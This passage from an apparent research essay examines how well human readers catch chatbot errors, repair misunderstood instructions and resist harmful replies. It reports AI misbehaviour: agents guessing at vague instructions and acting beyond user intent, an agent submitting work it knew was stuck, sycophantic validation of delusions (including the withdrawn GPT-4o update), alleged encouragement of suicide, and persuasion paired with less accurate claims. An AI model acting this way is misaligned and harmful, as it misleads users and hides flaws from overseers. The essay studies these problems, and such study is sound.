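*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this willingness directly. The 3,132 participants received questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in written text, and the model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

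In one experiment, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 3%. Those with the model were free to ignore it and could say they didn't know just as easily as the others. In a later experiment, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not anyone had asked for it, like the summaries search engines now show above their results, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

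People with the model therefore answered more questions and got fewer right. In one experiment, 28% of responses were correct without the model and 11% with it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 out of 100 without the model to 76 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would restore caution more in people without the model than in those with it. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. When they were reminded of these stakes before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 32% to 41% without the model and from 2% to 8% with it, a similar small effect in both groups. People with money at risk also asked for advice less often, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, and were right somewhat more often.

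The experiments give a reason to doubt that *a* stays low once advice is always at hand, because having a fluent answer seems to make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. But film trivia is limited evidence. Declining to name a color is different from declining to send a letter or run a command, and people lose nothing by guessing at a quiz when no money is at stake. Answering more questions would also be sensible if the assistant were usually right.

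### Checking in everyday chats

In experiments, people do unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Records of real use avoid that problem, but researchers then don't know which outputs were wrong.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all held with its model Claude during one week in January 2026. Anthropic used another instance of Claude to record whether users did certain things in each conversation, such as checking a fact or asking the model to explain its reasoning. About one in eight conversations produced an artifact, the company's term for a document, piece of code, app or similar output.

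People making artifacts gave more instructions. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that people may treat a polished result as finished because it looks finished.

That would make the reader a weaker safeguard, since people tend to use work that looks finished. But the company offers two other explanations, and the data can't rule out either. Factual precision may matter less for a page layout than for a legal analysis. People may also check an artifact outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. A programmer who runs a script and sees it crash has caught an error, even without mentioning it in the chat. The differences are also small,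 and they concern how often people check, not how often checking works.

### Invented citations in court

The longest public list of errors that readers failed to catch comes from court decisions. Language models sometimes make up legal cases, including names and quotations, and lawyers and litigants have cited them in court filings. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects the decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. It also includes a few cases in which the use of AI was not confirmed.

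Charlotin's count of AI hallucination cases in legal filings rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin's page showed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by November 23.

A decision appears in Charlotin's list only if a model invents a case, the person filing misses it or doesn't look, somebody else notices, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The list leaves out every invented case that a lawyer deleted from a draft, and every one that no judge noticed. Charlotin states that the list does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Its 2,334 decisions would be a poor record for the people who read the drafts if models had put invented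 cases into 10,000 of them, but a very good one if the number were 10 million. The list can't be used to calculate how often readers catch invented cases, because it counts only failures and not the total number of drafts that contained such cases.

The trend is also hard to interpret. A rising count could mean that readers had become careless, that more people were using AI, or that judges had begun to look for errors. During 2026 the quarterly numbers fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would mean there were fewer errors to catch, not that readers caught a larger share of them. Some of the decline may also disappear as more cases are found. The total includes 944 cases from before 2026, but the list held only 690 in the middle of December 2025, so Charlotin has probably kept finding older cases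 and may later add more to the recent quarters.

In the most famous case of fabricated citations, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Like the hesitant participants in Liu and colleagues' ranking task, they responded to doubts with more text from the same source. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

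The second and third readers eventually stopped the error. In court, an opponent has every reason to find fault and a judge can demand the original, but someone asking a chatbot about a rash has no opponent or judge to check the answer. The first reader in court is often not a lawyer, either. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions on the list involve people representing themselves.

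Researchers can count invented references in scientific papers without waiting for someone to report them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against the published literature, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Preprint sites and journals removed only a fraction of such references. The share that authors catch is still unknown, because nobody knows how many invented references they removed before submitting. But each one that remained had got past at least one author, who could have looked it up in a minute. If courts check references no better than journals do, a list like Charlotin's might miss many errors.

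### Reasons to expect better from readers

These experiments probably understate how well readers catch errors, because the errors were hard to spot by design. Liu and colleagues avoided anything obviously absurd, and Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that mislead people even without a chatbot. Readers are much better at catching obvious errors, such as a restaurant recommendation in the wrong country or a recipe with a kilo of salt, which these experiments did not test.

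Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use outside help, which ruled out what may be the most natural way to check an answer. When Rathi and colleagues gave participants a choice, they preferred to look up about a third of the confidently worded English answers. Some people caught errors even under poor conditions. Bean and colleagues saw participants without medical training steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes. One participant seems to have withheld a symptom on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

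Readers differ greatly in how likely they are to follow a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who did well on a short intelligence test were much less likely to do so, and people who said they trusted AI were much more likely. Study 2 replicated the result for trust but not the one for intelligence.

Stakes and experience also help to some extent, as the paid groups show. Twenty cents is a much weaker incentive than the risk of losing one's own photographs, and none of the participants faced a command that could destroy anything. Researchers have tested such commands separately, with permission prompts. The lawyers in *Mata* did have their reputations at stake, but they lacked the quick feedback that Shaw and Nave's paid group received after every puzzle. Most chatbot users lack it too, because the effects of bad advice often take weeks to appear, if they appear at all.

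Expertise is the most plausible reason a reader would catch more errors, but these experiments didn't test experts with wrong advice about their own fields. Bean and colleagues cite studies of doctors with unexpected results. In one, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors who had a language model barely outperformed doctors who didn't, and the model alone outperformed both groups. The doctors seem to have rejected a lot of correct advice rather than simply deferring to the AI. Like not consulting the model at all, this protects patients from its errors only by also discarding useful advice.

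The legal record may offer indirect evidence that readers catch many errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialized legal research tools, and Hicks cites a survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work. With that much use and that many errors, a couple of thousand decisions worldwide is a small number. Courts surely miss some invented cases but are unlikely to miss nearly all of them, so lawyers are probably removing a large share before filing, either by checking them or by not using them. This inference rests on two loosely matched figures and applies best to invented cases, which anyone can look up. Hicks also mentions arguments that subtly hurt the client, which a database search won't reveal.

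The models in these experiments were old by late 2026. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, and Shaw and Nave, Bean and colleagues, and Rathi and colleagues all used GPT-4o. This matters most for the medical study, where a better model might have asked for the missing symptoms. It matters less where the researchers planted the errors, because those experiments test whether readers catch them. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newer models often answered correctly. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, whose answer readers would also be least likely to know.

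## How do readers repair instructions that the model misunderstood?

A chatbot's answer can be accurate but useless if the model misunderstood the request. For example, someone asks for a "short" summary, gets a full page, and types "three sentences, please". Readers can usually fix a misunderstood instruction with one more message like this, and they do it so routinely that it is easy to overlook as a safeguard.

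People leave things out of requests mainly because they already know what they mean, or because they don't know what matters, as when participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study omitted symptoms. The model guesses at what is missing, and the reader sees the guess and asks again. In one respect this is easier than catching a false statement, because a reader who may have no idea whether a drug dose is right still knows better than anyone what they meant to ask for.

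### Repair and grounding

In 1977 the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described how people in everyday talk deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, a process they called repair. They distinguished pointing out a problem from fixing it, and argued that speakers usually fix problems in their own talk. Schegloff later described the kind of repair closest to chat use, in which a reply reveals that the other person misunderstood, and the first speaker says "no, I meant the other one". The first speaker had no reason to think anything was unclear until the wrong reply came.

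The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding in 1991 as the work people do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod may be enough for gossip, while a pilot reads an altitude back to the controller. Clark and Brennan also pointed out that the harm a mistake does, and the effort needed to repair it, depend on the medium. In a chat window, mistakes do little harm and take little effort to repair.

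In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) measured who repairs misunderstandings when one party is a language model. They used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from two sets of real conversations with OpenAI's models and from one set in which a person played the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to the models, but in 3% of their messages to the human assistants. Among people who used one of the chat services repeatedly, 10.7% of sessions were also restarts of an abandoned attempt from the previous half hour.

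The models asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while their users did so in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models ask too little. However, the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, so asking too little can't by itself explain why people had to correct the models so much more often. The tasks differed between the datasets, and the human assistants asked far more follow-up questions relative to their users than the models did. The 18% also includes only repairs, and nobody knows how many misreadings the users overlooked.

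A follow-up message does not always repair a misunderstanding. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the loss came from spreading the instruction over several messages, not from rewording it. The models tended to commit to an early guess and then build on it.

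Restating everything at the end of the same conversation helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored with the original instruction. A reader whose corrections aren't working therefore does better to open a new chat and put everything into one message. The simulated users were less helpful than many real ones, since they added details without saying which of the model's guesses was wrong. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

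### Cleaning up the customer records

Suppose the owner of the plumbing firm asks a model to "clean up the old customer records". This could reasonably mean at least three things. For each one, the table shows what goes wrong if the model acts on it but the owner meant another.

| The model's reading | Cost of a misreading in chat | Cost if an agent acts on it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Correct typing errors and merge duplicates | One more message | A father and son with the same name may now be a single customer, whom someone has to separate by hand |
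| Move inactive customers to an archive | One more message | Those customers stop getting their yearly service reminders until somebody notices and moves them back |
| Delete inactive customers | One more message | The firm loses addresses, job histories and guarantees, and only a backup can restore them |

"Old" is unclear too. It could mean customers who haven't called for years, or records the firm created long ago, which may include those of its most loyal customers.

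*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on similar requests for running and maintaining software. Its benchmark measures whether an agent given a harmless but vague instruction acts on the wrong target or goes beyond what the user intended. Such violations appeared consistently across the agents and models tested.

In chat, it makes sense for the model to guess what an unclear instruction means rather than ask. Suppose answering a question takes the reader one minute, correcting a wrong guess also takes one minute, and the model guesses wrong one time in ten. Guessing then takes an average of six seconds of the reader's time, while asking takes a full minute. More generally, if *q* is the chance of a wrong guess, *L* is the time lost to a wrong guess and *k* is the time needed to answer a question, the model should ask only when *qL* is greater than *k*. In chat, *L* is about the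 same as *k*, so guessing saves time as long as the model is sometimes right.

If the same model can delete records, and restoring them takes two working days (960 minutes), guessing loses 96 minutes on average, while asking still takes one. These numbers are invented and assume that the owner notices every wrong guess, but they illustrate how a tendency to guess that suits a chatbot can be a serious fault in an agent.

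### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in coding agents, because they can test whether the finished program does what the user wanted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write vaguer versions of 500 real software problem reports that human reviewers had judged complete. Agents received the full report, the vague one alone, or the vague one with the option to question a simulated user, played by another model that had the full report.

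The researchers had to make questions compulsory in the third condition because agents otherwise seldom asked any. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models prepared by exploring the code, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about information that was not in the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

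In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents full or vague reports and let them decide whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask for clarification on 44% of the vague reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and on 18% when told that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Llama, under the stronger instructions, asked questions about nearly every report, including the full ones, so users would soon stop reading them.

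Two later experiments used newer models. *SWE-Clar*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client for as long as they liked, but only before they started programming. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), hid three to five gaps in each task, most of which became visible only after work had started. In one database task, for example, agents had to count "quick pit stops", but the task didn't define "quick". Agents could question a simulated human at any time.

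| Task and model | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Success with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Freelance software, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Database queries with hidden gaps, Claude Opus 4.6 | near zero | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Database queries with hidden gaps, GPT-5.3-Codex | near zero | 5.3% | 86.0% |
| Software changes with hidden gaps, Claude Opus 4.6 | near zero | 9.4% | 69.1% |

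The first two rows give the share of tasks completed. The others give the share completed in at least one of three attempts.

Asking for the missing information helps a lot, but in every row it helps much less than having the information from the start. The drop in the last three rows is partly due to the test's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never complete without help, and an agent that resolved three gaps out of four still failed. Their simulated human also answered "irrelevant question" to any question that didn't address a planted gap, whereas a real colleague might have guessed what the agent needed.

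In another way, such experiments are easier for the model than real use. Li and colleagues instructed their agents to clarify the important details. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed, gave its agents the warning "This task may be missing critical information." Real users rarely add such a warning to a vague request, because they don't know the request is vague.

### Why agents stop and why users interrupt

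Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real-world use through millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but could examine only individual tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations themselves.

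Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic identified the most common reasons for these stops and interruptions from 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between a user message and the next stop.

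| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
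| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Harder tasks may also contain more gaps, so an agent that noticed a fixed share of them would ask more questions.

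The 13% and the 32% are shares of different totals, so they don't show whether the agent or the user does more of the repairing. The 32% also combines corrections of a misreading with additions, such as the location of a file. Still, in about a third of interruptions, the person supplied or corrected something the agent had not stopped to ask about. People therefore still repair instructions when they use agents, at least when they are watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many of these users probably were watching.

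Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user message set off around ten agent actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent therefore made most choices of method, and the user might learn of them only afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that less human oversight gives agents more room to misread what users intend.

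Users who are experts in the task recover from trouble more often than novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This contrast is partly circular, because Anthropic's classifier used a tendency to correct Claude as one sign of expertise.

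### Asking and noticing

An agent that asks good questions can't fully replace a reader who notices a misreading. To ask what "clean up" means, the agent first has to recognize that the phrase has a second meaning. The owner of the plumbing firm can catch the mistake without recognizing this, just by seeing customers they want to keep on a list marked for deletion.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what agents fail to ask about. The researchers made the goal, the background information or the rules vague or missing in 48 computer tasks, then ran five models in four kinds of agent software. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs and kept to the rules in 98.7%. Without the goal, they completed only 13.8%. Without the rules, they still completed 77.5%, but they kept to the missing rules in only 4.7%, and no run both completed the task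 and kept to the rules.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers from the same agents' results with full instructions. Answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. Agents can continue working without the rules but not without a goal, and the estimates imply that they asked questions in about 30% of runs without a goal and about 5% of runs without the rules.

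Nobody had told the agents the rules, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that broke them, so it would be unfair to call the 4.7% disobedience. A new employee might have done the same. But an owner who never thought to say "keep anyone with a guarantee" has also left a rule unstated, and would have stated it at once on seeing the list.

Another difficulty is that an agent can't settle everything at the start, while the user is still at the keyboard. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps that Trinh and colleagues had planted, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The same is true of human freelancers. In the Upwork conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

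An agent that detects a gap may still not act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Models can also misunderstand the answers they get. Li and colleagues found that models misstated between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

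Asking first has advantages over relying on the reader to catch mistakes. The question comes before any damage is done, and it helps even a user who would have skimmed the result. An agent can also find problems that the user has forgotten. If it searches the records and finds 40 inactive customers with valid guarantees, it can ask about them before deleting anything. An owner who saw only a list of names might approve the deletion.

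Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with a reward for each question that addressed a gap planted in the instructions and a smaller penalty for each that didn't. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions about software. *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training on measurements of which missing details most affect success. Both methods need gaps that somebody has already identified, so they may help least with ambiguities that nobody foresaw.

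An agent can also state its guess and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to vague queries into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. A stated assumption gives the reader something to correct, much as a chatbot's first attempt does. This works nearly as well for a research report as it does in chat, since the worst outcome is a wasted report. But if the agent deletes something, the correction comes too late unless the agent worked on a copy or first presented a plan that the user read.

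Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent's owner can usually still repair a misreading after the agent has acted, but the repair takes longer than typing another message, and the owner first has to find out about the misreading.

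## What happens when the reader is the one harmed?

Some chatbot replies harm the person reading them. A model may encourage self-harm, confirm a delusion, foster dependence, flatter someone into a bad decision, or argue them into a false belief. The person best placed to stop the harm is then also its victim, and the reply may impair the judgment they need to recognize it. By contrast, an owner who finds that an agent has deleted the wrong customer records can still see the mistake, because the deletion leaves their judgment intact.

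### Why the filter fails

A reply that changes what a person believes or feels, unlike a faulty command, has had its effect by the time they finish reading, so most of the steps between advice and action are missing. Self-harm and violence are partial exceptions because the person still has to act, which leaves time for second thoughts or for someone else to step in.

The reader's judgment, the most useful of the remaining links, may itself be impaired. Suppose a man who has begun to suspect his neighbors of spying on him asks a chatbot whether the flickering lights on his router could be a sign of it. He will judge the answer with the same suspicion that prompted the question, so a "yes" will look to him like a good answer. Repair can work against him too. If the model replies that the router is probably faulty, he may object that it has missed the point, and a model inclined to agree will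 then change its answer to support his suspicion.

Persuasion poses a slightly different problem. The reader may start with good judgment, but the conversation changes it, and they then assess the conversation from their new point of view.

A second reader, such as a parent or a doctor, could still notice the harm, but chats are private. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Habib said the family had never worried about Mathias using ChatGPT, which the boy had started using for schoolwork.

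### What the lawsuits allege

Habib alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot continued the conversation and romanticized death. His suit was one of 33 against OpenAI that a San Francisco court was handling together on December 1, 2026, up from about a dozen early in the year. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) names the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, among the best known.

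Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in them. In its court answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can recommend a helpline on most days and still fail on a critical one. In a 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down and said it was working to keep them reliable in long conversations.

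Another suit concerns the death of Suzanne Adams, 83, who police said was killed in August 2025 by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, before he killed himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. Adams was not the user, so in principle a human reader stood between her and the model, but her estate claims that the model had made that reader's judgment worse. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause that case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

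State governments have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits that state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, after a similar one from Florida in June. The main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents.

The first prominent case involved Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The Ninth Circuit had drawn a similar line between a chart and a mushroom guide. No jury heard the case, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google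 had agreed in principle to settle several families' suits, on undisclosed terms and with no admission of liability in the filings.

Character.AI still faces a suit from Kentucky's attorney general. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports allegations that the company's chatbot characters urged users to starve and injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi could not reproduce this behavior in October 2026, after the company had added safety measures. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, and according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court approved rules for selling the company on November 4.

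Google also faces a claim over its own chatbot, Gemini. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued Chromebook, drew her into an obsession and "coached" her in planning suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved to a federal court in California in early November 2026.

The deaths are established, but the chatbots' part in them is still an allegation. So far, courts have ruled only on which claims may go ahead and where. OpenAI, for example, argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law. Plaintiffs also choose which messages to quote, and nobody can observe what the same person would have done without a chatbot. But the conversations often survive, which is an advantage over most evidence about chat. If the San Francisco cases reach trial, both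 sides can argue from complete logs.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* gives the shares, and TechBriefly (2025) gives the total of more than 800 million weekly users. The newest comparable figures are in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. The table compares the two sets of figures, although OpenAI counted people and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations.

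| Sign | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users in a week |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a week |
| Heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a week |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | Claude conversations |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
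| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Claude conversations |

Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

The first three rows count people who show signs of a crisis, whatever caused it. Many people in any large population are in crisis. In an American government survey for 2022, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A yearly figure for one country isn't directly comparable with a weekly one for the whole world, but it shows why a chatbot with no influence on anyone would still receive a great many messages from suicidal people. OpenAI's estimates indicate how often a model's reply matters a great deal, but not how often the reply did harm.

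### Conversations that distort judgment

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring the model's role. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest.

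Among conversations with at least moderate potential to distort reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the model agrees with what the user already believes. Outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe cases, users described glitches, coincidences and social media posts as signs of a conspiracy, and the model answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most users actively sought validation and built on it. Like the man with the router, they did a lot of checking with the model, but few tested the belief against reality. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

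The risk is higher when people discuss personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the model wrote series of romantic messages that users seem to have sent as written. A few users came back to say they regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

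User ratings show what these readers noticed. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values. One plausible explanation is that someone who messages an ex-partner gets an answer, often a painful one, while someone who believes in secret surveillance may never encounter anything that contradicts the belief.

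These figures are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale when the finding concerns the top level. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it missed people who regretted something and never told Claude. It also covered only Anthropic's product. The study found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether new models, different users or greater openness about personal problems caused the rise.

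### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, participants were randomly assigned to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those with the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Because assignment was random, the flattery caused the difference, at least in what people said they intended just after the chat. It is not known whether any of them later lost friends as a result.

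OpenAI encountered the same preference on a much larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted screenshots of the model praising absurd plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the model had tried to please users by flattering them, and also by validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

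Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users had approved of flattery addressed to themselves, but people who saw screenshots of the model flattering someone else quickly recognized the problem.

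This case bears unusually clearly on the argument about readers because the users were the same before, during and after those few days, while the behavior came and went with the model. OpenAI published no figures on harm, so the case shows that changing the model changed people's exposure to a risk, but not how many were hurt. The withdrawal also did not remove all sycophancy, since ChatGPT went back to an earlier GPT-4o. Raine died about two weeks before the update, and according to Fortune (2025), seven suits filed that November allege that OpenAI originally released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

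Anthropic's training methods don't automatically protect the reader either. Developers often train a language model using a preference model, which predicts which answers people would like. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write several answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used a standard preference model to pick the best. Picking from more answers imitates stronger training pressure, but it hardly changed the share of picked answers that were disempowering. This preference model therefore neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

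### Dependence

The evidence on emotional dependence is mostly correlational. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may chat more. Everyone had the chatbot, so the study can't show the effect of having one compared with having none.

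The same doubt applies to the Claude data. In about a quarter of the conversations with marked reliance, the user's other support had collapsed, with friends or family absent, estranged or rejected. The chatbot might have displaced those people, or the user might have turned to it because they had no one else.

Dependence makes the other harms harder to prevent. Somebody who relies on a chatbot every day is likely to have very long conversations, and OpenAI found its safeguards less dependable in those. Attachment can also make it harder to replace a faulty model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

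### Persuasion

The persuasion experiments are the largest and the best controlled. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

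Few people can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation, which makes it hard for the reader to act as a filter. A participant could at least have worked out the answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles alone.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Shifts like these could decide a close election if they lasted and reached enough people, but they also mean that most participants kept their view. The participants had also agreed to a political discussion, which most voters would not do.

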